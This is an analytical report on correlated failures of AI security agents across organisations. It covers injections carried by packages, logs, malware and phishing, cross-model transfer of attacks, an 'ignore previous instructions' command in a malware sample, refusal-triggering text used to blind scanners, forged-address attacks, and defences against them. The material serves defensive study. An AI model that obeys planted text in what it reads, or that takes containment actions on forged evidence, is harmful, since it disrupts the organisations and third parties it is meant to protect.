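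The researchers designed the material for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. The institute reports repeated successes but no success rate, so the test shows that one text can work on models from two companies, but not how reliably.

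The jqwik line was much cruder. According to the institute, Claude Code recognised it and stopped, but other agents did not. This matches the results for AIOpsDoom, where a plausible explanation worked much better than a command.

Neither case involved a SOC, and the researchers altered only their own copy of geopy, not the package that its users install. But text in a package can also reach security agents, because programs write error messages to logs and some of those messages come from the packages they use. A planted message would appear in the logs of every organisation that ran the affected code, and would seem to come from its own trusted software. The agents would not all read it on the same day, because organisations install updates at different times. A user found the jqwik line two days after its release, early enough to warn anyone who waits a week before updating.

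## Would agents at different organisations make the same mistake at the same time?

One crafted item can cause trouble at many organisations at once only if their agents all read it, respond to it in the same way, and act at about the same time. Scans, bulk email, threat-intelligence feeds and software packages can all bring the same item to many agents. Anyone who claims that shared inputs make errors "correlated by design" is assuming that the other two conditions are also met.

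Whether agents respond alike depends on how much their chance of error varies from one input to another. Software engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1980s to find out whether several versions of the same program would fail together.

### How a shared input links errors

Let X be an input that many agents read, p(X) the chance that an agent errs on it, and m the average of p(X) over all the inputs that turn up. Suppose that agents err independently once X is fixed, so that on a given item one agent's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give a short derivation of what follows:

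1. On a given input, the chance that two agents both err is p(X) × p(X), or p(X)².
2. Over all inputs, the chance is the average of p(X)². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so this is m² + Var(p(X)).
3. If the errors were independent overall, the chance would be only m². The excess, Var(p(X)), is the covariance of the two agents' errors.
4. Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single agent's errors gives the correlation. An error that happens with probability m has variance m(1 − m).

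The correlation between any two agents is therefore:

Var(p(X)) / [m(1 − m)]

An antivirus scanner that looks for exact bytes either always errs on a given input or never does, so p(X) is 1 or 0, the variance of p(X) is m(1 − m), and the correlation between two copies is 1. The correlation is zero when every input is equally likely to cause an error. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that errors are independent only in this case, and Popov and Littlewood doubt that it ever occurs in practice.

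Shared inputs therefore correlate errors only if some inputs are more misleading than others, which is almost certainly true of logs and emails. If each organisation's agent read only its own unrelated inputs, the errors would be uncorrelated even if every agent ran the same model. To that extent "correlated by design" is a fair description, though the correlation could be weak or strong.

To illustrate the effect of the correlation, suppose that agents at 1,000 organisations read the same material every day. On 99 days in 100, no agent makes a mistake. On the remaining day, each agent has a 30% chance of making one.

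- The average chance of error, m, is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, or three errors a day across all the organisations.
- The average of p(X)² is 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009, so the variance is 0.0009 − 0.000009 = 0.000891.
- The correlation is 0.000891 / (0.003 × 0.997), or about 0.30.

About 300 errors occur on the bad day and none on the other days. If the agents erred independently at the same average rate, a day with even 15 errors would come once in several thousand years. The correlation doesn't change the average number of errors, but it concentrates them all on one day.

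The misleading item appears on one day in 100 in ordinary traffic, but an attacker who has found it can send it at any time. If the attacker sent it every day, p(X) would always be 0.3 and the correlation would fall to zero, even though 300 organisations would make the mistake daily. A low correlation in past data is therefore weak evidence that an attack would cause few simultaneous mistakes. The relevant measure is p(X) for the worst input that an attacker can find and deliver.

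The formula also assumes that agents do not influence one another. If one organisation's mistaken block reached a feed and another organisation's agent treated it as evidence, the errors could spread further than the original item did.

### From 1,000 organisations to 36 wrong actions

In the example, every agent read the item and every error led to a wrong action. In practice, many agents would never see the item, and many of those that did would lack the authority to act. Suppose, again for illustration, that 60% of the 1,000 organisations have an agent that reads the item. Of those 600, 30% let the agent act alone, which leaves 180. If 20% of those agents err, agents at 36 organisations take the wrong action.

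The middle figure, 30%, may be too high, since surveys suggest that only about one SOC in ten lets AI act without approval. Using 10% would reduce the result from 36 organisations to 12. The last figure could be too high or too low. It is well above the rate at which hidden commands succeed against the best current models, but Barnes found wrong containment in 45% to 82.5% of simulated incidents, depending on the model. Raising the last figure to 50%, with the middle figure still at 30%, would give 90 organisations.

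Each percentage must also describe only the organisations that remain after the previous step. Organisations that let agents act alone might have tested them more carefully than others, or they might be small firms that run a cheap model and have nobody to check it. A success rate averaged over all agents would be wrong for either group.

Suppose the item that fools 36 organisations turns up one day in 100. The correlation between two organisations picked at random is then less than 0.04, but there are still 100 times the average number of errors on the day it turns up. With a thousand organisations, even a weak correlation between each pair can produce a large burst of errors.

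### Twenty-seven programs with the same blind spots

If organisations used different agents, they might be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Engineers hoped for the same benefit in critical software from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The reliability calculations assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

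In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs.

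Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the 1,255 inputs.

The shared failures involved programs from both universities, and no programmer had copied another. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, but computers round numbers, so the cosine comparison goes wrong in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. In the formula, this means p(X) was high for a few inputs and close to zero for the rest.

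*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports critics' objection that the students were not professional developers. It adds that the missile problem may be close to a worst case, because its logic hides many faults until certain inputs expose them all at once. Later experiments with better specifications and more testing produced fewer shared faults. In one, on aircraft flight control, a typical trio of programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program. In another, for NASA, the improvement was only fourfold. Knight and Leveson concluded only that diversity might bring less reliability than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

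Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

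Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. The specification asked for the smallest circle containing three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using a different agent did not reliably prevent this. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Diversity still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible trio of programs, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But more than half of individual failures came from one bad program, which the other two members of a trio could usually outvote. Voting could not correct mistakes that most of a trio shared, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

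When organisations use different agents, each organisation acts on its own agent's conclusion, so the other agents cannot outvote one that is wrong. Diversity can only limit how many organisations err on the same item. The random inputs in these experiments also rarely hit a weakness that the agents share, whereas an attacker would look for one.

### Do language models fail on the same questions?

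*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models' mistakes, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If SOCs all move to the best models available, their agents may make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to several organisations.

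Kim and colleagues also simulated a situation similar to many SOCs reading the same item. Up to 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model, ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. With language models, about 20% got none. Some of that agreement was presumably correct, since some applicants did not suit the job. But if one model underrated an applicant, the applicant could not rely on another model to rate them higher.

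How many independent opinions do several models provide? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Many of these items are ambiguous sentences, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. But disagreement among people explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent voting would have achieved. People's difficulty with an item therefore only partly explains why the models get it wrong together, so a human reviewer may not be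 able to guess which items will mislead them.

Correlations between pairs of agents can also understate how often all the agents fail together. Suppose two agents each err half the time, independently, and a third errs exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, but all three err together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent agents would. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and reports a real example. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems out of 330, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

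Buying from different suppliers seems to help less than one would expect. In Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pairs of open models from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' judgements, it rose slightly instead. The reason lies in a more general version of the formula, for two agents with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

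chance that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Only the second term depends on the correlation, and it accounted for about half of the shared errors. Pairing a model with a more diverse partner can therefore leave the total number of shared errors unchanged if that partner also makes more mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues got these figures from simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, but the models' written answers had a similar correlation. The share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so which models are paired matters much more than whether they come from different families.

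These four studies show that models share weaknesses on ordinary questions, but none of them used security logs or an attacker. This may be the most relevant finding for false evidence, because an agent that misreads a misleading log entry is making an ordinary mistake of judgement. Injected instructions instead exploit a model's tendency to follow commands, which researchers have tested separately.

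### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

Public competitions have produced thousands of working injections, and organisers can replay each one on other models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

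| Model on which the attack first worked | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (the most resistant) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, more than 10% on each of the rest |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks transferred well from strong models to weak ones but poorly in the other direction. An attacker who does not know which model a target uses would therefore do best with a text that works on the most resistant one. Such texts are rare. Only 44 of the replayed attacks had originally worked on Opus 4.5, which resisted 99.5% of attempts in the competition. But one may be enough to reach many organisations, since a single template, with minor changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

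The rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger. They could also adapt a text that had worked on one model until it worked on another, which makes the models look more alike than they are. However, the organisers counted an attack as successful only if it also met conditions that an attacker who wants an outage might not need to meet, such as hiding the harmful action from the user.

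An earlier competition produced similar evidence. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which drew on 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models, reports that models from the same provider had similar weaknesses. It warns that attacks that work on more than one model could cause correlated failures across different AI systems.

*CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on suppressing injections, replayed attacks from a competition on models they were not written for, and only about 7% worked. However, the attacks that worked on gpt-oss overlapped with those that worked on Qwen3-30B, an unrelated model, far more than chance would predict. Nearly all the successful attacks forged the format in which an agent receives messages and tool calls. Attacks that relied on encoding or disguising the text almost never transferred.

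The average success rate can therefore be low even when the correlation is high. Most texts fail nearly everywhere and a few work in many places, which makes Var(p(X)) large compared with m. An attacker can discard the failures in advance by testing texts on models that anyone can rent or download.

### How many models do security products depend on?

If most security agents ran on two or three base models (the general-purpose models that companies build their products on), an attacker would need to fool only those. There appears to be no public count of which base models security products use, so nobody outside the vendors can tell how concentrated the market is. Customers who buy the same agent presumably run the same model in most cases, and Crowley's survey suggests that many SOCs never customise their AI products.

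Product names don't reliably show whether two agents use different models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An organisation that bought a second agent for diversity could end up with two agents that run on nearly the same model.

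An attacker can fool agents at more organisations at once if many of them use the same base model. As an illustration, suppose an attacker's text fools 40% of agents on one base model and none on any other. If 1,000 organisations are spread evenly over ten base models, the text fools agents at 40 of them. If half the organisations use one of the ten models and the attacker targets that model, the text fools agents at 200. An attacker who picked a model at random would reach 40 organisations on average in both cases, so the extra danger arises because the attacker can choose the most popular model.

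One advantage of relying on a few models is that a few companies can fix a weakness for everyone, whereas Bitcoin's developers had to deal with dozens of antivirus vendors. But a bad model update would spread just as widely.

### What pulls agents apart

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may obey a text once and ignore it the next time. Many of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed failed on the same model they had originally beaten. This randomness may spare an individual organisation, but it does little to protect a large group. If each of 1,000 agents independently errs with probability 0.3, between 250 and 350 of them will almost always err.

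Chance has little effect on how an agent responds to some texts. In Shah's tests, GPT-4o consistently refused one text and consistently obeyed another. Five runs of each are too few to show that the second text always works, but an agent this consistent behaves much like the old antivirus scanners.

Local settings make more difference, provided they include real restrictions. Kohli found that rewording the question or changing how much randomness the models used barely changed the number of effective votes. But the attacks replayed in CounterSteer came with two warnings to the agent about untrusted instructions. Removing both warnings raised the success rate from 7% to 25%, but keeping either one held it near 7%. Shah's instruction to report without acting cut most models' obedience to malicious instructions to almost nothing. Such settings make agents at different organisations behave differently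 only if the organisations choose different ones, and every customer who keeps a vendor's default has the same setting.

Each agent reads its own organisation's data alongside the shared item, so one agent may reject a claim that another accepts. These differences do much less to prevent shared mistakes if the item names a cloud service that nearly every organisation uses, because the service will appear in their records.

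In Popov and Littlewood's analysis, if two organisations' agents have different chances of error on the same input, the covariance of those chances replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance can be negative, which means that inputs more likely to mislead one agent tend to be less likely to mislead the other. Bishop describes a pair of nuclear-safety programs that never failed together, because one always failed by giving a 1 and the other by giving a 0. Security agents might differ in a similar way if some tend to isolate a machine when in doubt and others tend to close the alert. An attacker trying to cause needless isolation would then mostly fool the agents that isolate when in doubt.

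Agents with different permissions can still be misled together, but their permissions limit how many can turn the mistake into an outage. An agent that can only write a summary will write a false one. Permissions also determine the kind of harm, since one agent may be able to block an address and another only to disable an account. Even if 180 agents in the earlier example could act alone, perhaps only some would have the tool needed to take the action the attacker wanted.

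### Close enough together to matter

Agents' errors can add up even when they start at different times, if they last long enough to overlap. Suppose 36 organisations block the same service, starting at even intervals over two days. If each takes four hours to notice and undo its block, an average of three blocks are in force at any time. If all 36 start within an hour, they all overlap for about three hours. If each block takes a week to undo, all 36 overlap for about five days, even with their starts spread over two days.

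The agents are fast, and Google's finishes its triage within minutes. In Barnes's simulation, the models differed widely in when they first took a containment action, with averages ranging from step 4.1 to step 10.6 of 15. Those steps are turns in the simulation and don't measure time. If a real agent investigates in minutes, such differences would spread the errors over minutes or perhaps an hour.

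Delivery takes longer and varies more, from hours for a mass email to weeks for a software package. If an item spreads slowly, the first victims have time to warn the rest, provided they realise that their own agent caused the outage.

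## Who would gain from such an attack, and has one happened?

Most intruders want a security agent to do nothing. Someone who is stealing data or preparing to demand a ransom needs time inside the network, and any containment action, even against the wrong machine, prompts people to investigate. The action may also, by chance, disable an account or isolate a machine that the intruder is using.

An outage also exposes the attacker's method. If a text made agents at 50 companies isolate their mail servers, all 50 would look for the cause. Some would find the text in their logs, the vendor would start blocking it, and customers could switch off automatic containment in the meantime. By contrast, probably nobody notices when a text makes an agent dismiss a phishing email, so the attacker can use it again the next day. Attackers who want money therefore usually gain more by using a weakness shared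 by many agents to stay hidden.

### Who might want an outage anyway

A saboteur, such as a government's hackers during a war, wants the outage itself and may need only one. Misleading agents would let the saboteur disrupt organisations without breaking into any of them, though a saboteur who can already break in has better tools. The damage would be hard to predict and could hit the saboteur's own side. Unless the agents deleted files, staff could also undo the damage much faster than they could rebuild wiped machines.

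An extortionist would have less to gain. Victims pay ransomware gangs because they can't decrypt their files alone. In this attack, the victim could lift the block and require human approval for the next one. That would slow the victim's response to real attacks, but the extortionist would have little left to threaten them with.

Someone creating a diversion, as in LevelBlue's payroll scenario, needs only a few hours of confusion, but they normally don't need to confuse more than one victim.

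A competitor, a censor or someone with a grudge might want many defenders to block one service. The forged scans that got Tor relays shut down and the doctored files that misled antivirus scanners would fit this motive, though nobody has proved who was behind either.

Some people don't need to gain anything to try such an attack. When Google searched public websites for injections, it found pages with commands meant to make a visitor's AI assistant delete every file on the machine. Google thought these commands unlikely to succeed, and most of the people it found writing injections seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. A prank that worked on many agents would do as much damage as sabotage.

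### A thousand outages or one blocked company

In a broad attack, agents at many organisations would act against those organisations' systems. One text can't name machines at every organisation, so each agent would have to find the target for itself. Organisations can put their critical machines off limits to the agents, and they notice quickly when their network goes down.

A narrow attack, in which the agents all block the same outside company, would be easier for several reasons. The company has the same address or domain name everywhere, so even an indicator feed can carry the attack. An organisation that blocks an outside company by mistake may lose very little and have no reason to check. The blocked company can't see or change other organisations' firewalls. The blocks don't need to start at the same time, because uncorrected blocks accumulate.

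However, each mistake in a narrow attack does less harm. In the earlier example, agents at 36 of 1,000 organisations take the wrong action. If each blocks its own gateway, 36 organisations lose their connection, but if they all block the same supplier, the disruption is minor because the supplier loses contact with fewer than 4% of the organisations.

An attacker could do more damage by misleading the few companies that many others depend on, such as hosting companies, domain registrars and services that filter domain lookups. If a registrar wrongly suspends a domain, it becomes unavailable to everyone. The most likely victim is a business too small to be on vendors' lists of exceptions.

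### Malware written for an AI reader

Since 2025, researchers have found several pieces of malware containing text written for the AI tools that might examine them. In each case, the text seems intended to stop the tool from raising an alarm.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, a malware sample containing a blunt command to ignore previous instructions. The command failed against some of the models the researchers tested. The sample looked like an experiment or an isolated component, and the researchers could only speculate about why its author included the command.

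Later that year, Koi Security found similar text in a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. The package imitated a popular programming tool and stole passwords and keys from the machines of people who installed it. Its author had added a sentence to assure any AI reader that the code was legitimate. The program never used the sentence, and Koi does not know whether it fooled any security tool.

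People had downloaded the package 18,988 times, according to The Hacker News (2025). An open-source security project had flagged an earlier version in February 2024, but the package stayed available for so long because the registry did not remove it and the vulnerability databases did not extend their warnings to new versions.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt, in Mac malware that the researchers link with high confidence to North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about the AI tool's session expiring, the machine running out of memory or disk space, or operations repeatedly failing. A tool that treated them as real might abandon its analysis or cut it short. A month after somebody uploaded the file to VirusTotal, none of the site's conventional scanners flagged it, but such scanners don't interpret the messages as language, so the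 messages don't explain why the scanners missed it.

SentinelLABS examined the code and does not report that the messages stopped any tool. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), states that the malware causes AI tools to misinterpret or abort their analysis, which presents an intended effect as an actual one.

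The best evidence of success comes from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. The attackers began one sample with text that looked like material a model should refuse to discuss. If the model refused, the scanner might never report the malicious code further down, so the attackers did not need a verdict of "safe".

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) gave the file to several models in different ways. Claude refused in every setup, including the chatbot, the API and the coding agent. Gemini's API also blocked the analysis, although its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read to the end and recognised both the planted text and the malware. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model start to describe the malware correctly before a separate safety filter replaced its answer with a refusal.

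This looks very much like a correlated error, because two organisations that scanned the file with Claude in these setups would probably both have got a refusal, whatever else differed between them. But a refusal gives no verdict, so it hid the malware only if the organisation's software treated no answer as a clean result. Cohen tested models and did not trace an actual infection to a refusal.

An organisation could instead quarantine every file its model refuses to read. That would catch this sample, but an outsider might then get a log or mailbox quarantined by putting similar text in it, much as Wressnegger and colleagues did with virus signatures.

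Attackers also put a fake injection at the start of the malware in Hades, a related set of malicious Python packages. According to SC Media, the researchers who found it considered it a practical trick against naive systems that rely on a language model first, but said ordinary detection methods still worked.

### Romance novels in phishing emails

Researchers see such attempts most often in email. Bertiger and Wescott of the email-security company Sublime reported in May 2026 that attackers were filling phishing emails with hidden, harmless text in the hope of making the whole message look ordinary. One fake cloud-storage warning contained an Adidas newsletter in letters of zero size. A fake health-insurance message contained part of a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.

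Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but the hidden text gives no commands, so it is false evidence. By their count, injections with explicit commands, the kind that makes headlines, accounted for less than 1% of what they saw. Sublime's system caught both emails. Wescott told IT Brew that "we did not see it work", although he had seen a few dozen distinct examples in the week of the interview.

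A month later, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described phishing emails with text closer to an instruction. The text imitated information about the recipient's open browser tabs and was written as if an AI assistant were already narrating its work. Sublime's agent flagged these emails too. Scholten and Filar said that almost all the injections they had been seeing in real attacks were meant to produce a harmless verdict. The security company StrongestLayer found another example, reported by SC Media, in which the hidden text described a malicious email as a routine, low-risk invoice.

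Sublime sells protection against these emails and can describe only the ones it recognised, so its record of catching them is weak evidence of how many got through anywhere. The attackers' aim is much clearer than their success rate, and they did not try to get a legitimate sender blocked in any of these examples.

Real attacks that inject instructions through logs are less well documented. LevelBlue and Tenet planted their own texts to demonstrate the danger, so their results are not evidence that criminals do the same. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents, which suggests that their interest is growing.

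### What a fivefold rise in detections means

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, while detections of short ones stayed roughly stable. In May, the long texts approached 1% of everything the company observed. Long texts are more typical of injections hidden in documents, web pages and the output of other tools. Check Point concludes that the pattern is consistent with indirect prompt injection becoming a practical threat.

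The figure is a rate, so an increase in the number of prompts would not be enough to produce it. But Check Point also reports that prompts got longer because agents were reading large blocks of outside material, and longer prompts give a detector more chances to make a mistake. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000 would flag about 0.2% of harmless two-page prompts and 1% of harmless ten-page prompts, a fivefold rise without any attacks. This may not be what happened, but the published rates don't rule it out.

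Even if every detection was a real injection, the rate would not show whether an agent obeyed, whether it was a security agent, or what the injection was meant to achieve. Check Point found that the most common goal in attacks it reviewed in late 2025 was to extract the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. It also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 planted instructions, or about one in every 78,000. Marketers had planted some of them to make AI tools describe a product more favourably. But a count of injections can also miss false evidence entirely.

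Microsoft (2026) found the cause of one such spike by reading some of the messages. It had written a search for emails containing certain invisible characters, which attackers can use to hide instructions for an AI model. The first version kept flagging the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those, the search found about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

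The messages that Microsoft sampled came from a phishing campaign that inserted the characters into words such as "funding" so that ordinary filters would not recognise the words. The messages contained no instructions for AI. Someone who saw only that the count had risen 60-fold overnight might have reported it as a rise in prompt injection.

### Why there may be no case to report

None of these incidents shows language-model agents at several organisations taking the same harmful containment action, or even one such agent causing an outage in normal use. Nguyen's gateway was blocked during a test on a single deployed system. In the Tor and antivirus cases, older automation did respond harmfully at many organisations, but it did not read and reason about text. An obscure or unpublished incident involving language models could still exist.

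Poor reporting could hide small incidents. A company whose agent blocks a supplier by mistake will probably record a false alarm, correct it and move on. Finding the cause would require somebody to have kept the text that the agent read, and victims would have to share their findings to discover a common cause. Vendors can see many customers at once, but they have little reason to publicise their own agents' mistakes. Poor reporting is much less likely to hide a large incident, because if hundreds of companies lost their networks on the same day, somebody would probably trace it to their security software.

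A better explanation for the absence of a large incident is that AI agents lack the authority to cause one, since few security operations centers let AI act alone. The explanation with the most direct support is that attackers have little interest in causing one, because those who tailored malware or phishing to AI security tools nearly always wanted the tools to raise no alert.

These two explanations are connected, since an attacker has no reason to write text that triggers containment if few agents can carry it out. Bertiger and Wescott similarly expect few real attacks on agents that manage people's mailboxes until those agents are common.

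## Which defences stop a shared input from becoming a shared action?

If organisations let more agents contain attacks alone, attackers will have more reason to trigger containment. Suppose an attacker wants many companies to block a cloud mail service that they all use. At least four kinds of input could lead their agents to do it:

- An injected command: a username in a failed login tells any model that reads the log to block the mail service.
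- A false explanation: the attacker causes a burst of errors and plants text that blames the mail service for them and recommends a block.
- A forged fact: the attacker sends packets with the mail service's address as the sender, so firewalls record a scan from that address.
- A bad feed entry: a threat-intelligence feed that the companies trust lists the mail service as hostile.

Cleaning up text can help against the command and the false explanation. The forged address and the feed entry contain no suspicious text, so they need other defences.

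### Filters that read the text first

A filter can check each log entry for instructions before the agent sees it. Koutidis and colleagues used a language model as the filter and told it to let through entries that describe an attack but block entries that contain instructions. It blocked 189 of 200 malicious texts and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. Without the filter, the same model recognised only 50 of the 200 malicious texts.

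These results provide little evidence about false explanations, because the 200 texts were harmful requests that the researchers took from public collections, wrapped in log formats and sometimes disguised. AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses, by contrast, got past Microsoft's and Meta's filters every time. Even the best prompt-level defence that Pandey and Bhujang tried let through 11.8% of attacks on average.

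Another option is to label each item the model sees with its provenance and tell the model to refuse orders from untrusted sources. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because enforcement still depends on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. It recommends putting the check in separate software that every important action must pass through. Determined attackers adapt to published defences, so success rates measured against older attacks probably overstate how well a defence will work.

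### Replacing the attacker's words with labels

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built against their own attack, removes outsiders' text without trying to judge whether it is malicious. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent goes into service, a crawler lists the places where the application accepts input. The operators can add any that it missed.
2. AIOpsShield sends a unique marker to each of these places, then searches all the logs, measurements and traces for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker turns up.
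3. A language model writes a template for each affected kind of record. The template picks out the outsider-written fields and names them, for example "username". Software tests the template on random text and returns it to the model if it fails.
4. When the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12" and passes on the rest. The same contents always get the same label, and human operators can still read the original.

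Pasquini and colleagues made 228 templates for their three applications and repeated the attacks, none of which succeeded. However, AIOpsShield finds vulnerable fields with the same crawler and request generator that AIOpsDoom uses to plant its text, so the test was unlikely to reveal a field that both had missed. The researchers reply that defenders can also check the application's source code, which outsiders often cannot see.

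The labels hardly affected the agent's normal work: it completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. But the 12 tasks, each run three times, involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database user, and an engineer wouldn't need to read visitors' text to diagnose either. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time, with or without the labels, so those tasks could not show whether the labels made it worse.

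Security agents, however, need much of outsiders' text as evidence. Replacing that text with consistent labels would preserve some of the evidence, since an agent could still tell repeated failures for "User#12" from single failures for 300 different labels. But the labels would hide the text of emails and requested web addresses.

A SOC could have ordinary detection software read the original field and give the agent a fixed finding, such as "matches a known database attack". An attacker could still trigger that finding but could not attach an explanation to it. The agent would also be unable to notice new kinds of attack, which is one of the main reasons to use a language model. AIOpsShield therefore suits fields that the agent rarely needs to read, and suits emails and web requests much less.

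It also leaves some routes open. The caller's network address stays visible, because an outsider can influence it but cannot fill it with arbitrary text. The marker would also miss entries from threat-intelligence feeds and text that a software package prints, like the line in jqwik, because neither passes through the application's input fields.

### Taking the target from a trusted field

In LevelBlue's payroll example, a model's summary replaced the real source address with that of an innocent computer. Nguyen proposes a rule that would make such a summary much less dangerous by requiring every target of a privileged action to come from a trusted field that software has extracted from the original record and tagged with its provenance. The agent may propose a block, but not of an address that appears only in its own reasoning or in an attacker's free text.

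Nguyen's full set of defences reduced the number of scenarios with harmful actions from three of eight to none, but Nguyen does not report how much of the improvement came from this rule alone. The reasoning behind the rule is still strong, because the rule doesn't require the model to recognise an attack. Even a completely fooled agent could not block an address missing from the trusted fields.

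The rule must also specify which field can supply which target. A mail server's address appears in many legitimate records, so an agent could find it in a trusted field unrelated to the attack. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which everything that influenced the target must have permission to influence it and at least one source must authorise that particular value. An accurate record of an address is therefore not enough to justify blocking it.

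A forged sender address can satisfy Nguyen's rule even when every component works correctly. The attacker sends packets that give the mail service's address as the sender. The firewall records that address accurately, and software copies it into the source-address field, tagged as coming from the firewall. The agent sees what looks like a scan and proposes to block its source. The block goes ahead because the target came from a trusted field. Koutidis and colleagues' address-format check would not stop it either.

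The firewall's record is good evidence of what the packets contained but not of who sent them. *NLLog* (2026), which describes a tool for finding unusual log entries, assumes in its threat model that attackers cannot tamper with the logging system but can still choose values such as addresses and filenames. *Conflux* (2026) gives a proof about limiting an agent's authority and calls accurate provenance "the most contestable assumption" behind the proof.

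A SOC could require a completed connection from a source address before blocking it. This would have excluded the forged packets in the attack on Tor, but it would not protect people who share an address with a real attacker, such as other users of the same VPN.

### Evidence from somewhere the attacker cannot write

A SOC can also require trusted evidence before any containment action. Barnes labelled OpenSec's sources as untrusted, corroborated or verified, but agents in the simulator could act without consulting trusted evidence, and often did.

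*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) describes Agent-Lock, a prototype that requires an agent to submit a structured request before acting, naming the action, its target and the supporting records. Separate software refuses a high-impact action unless the source of the evidence has a high enough trust score. The score rises or falls depending on whether earlier evidence from that source proved reliable.

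This should stop most injected commands, because an order in a username field is not trusted evidence. It is less certain to stop a false explanation, because the attacker can cause real errors that seem to support it. A trust score based on past performance gives little protection against forged packets, because a firewall that has been reliable for years will record them as accurately as any other packets.

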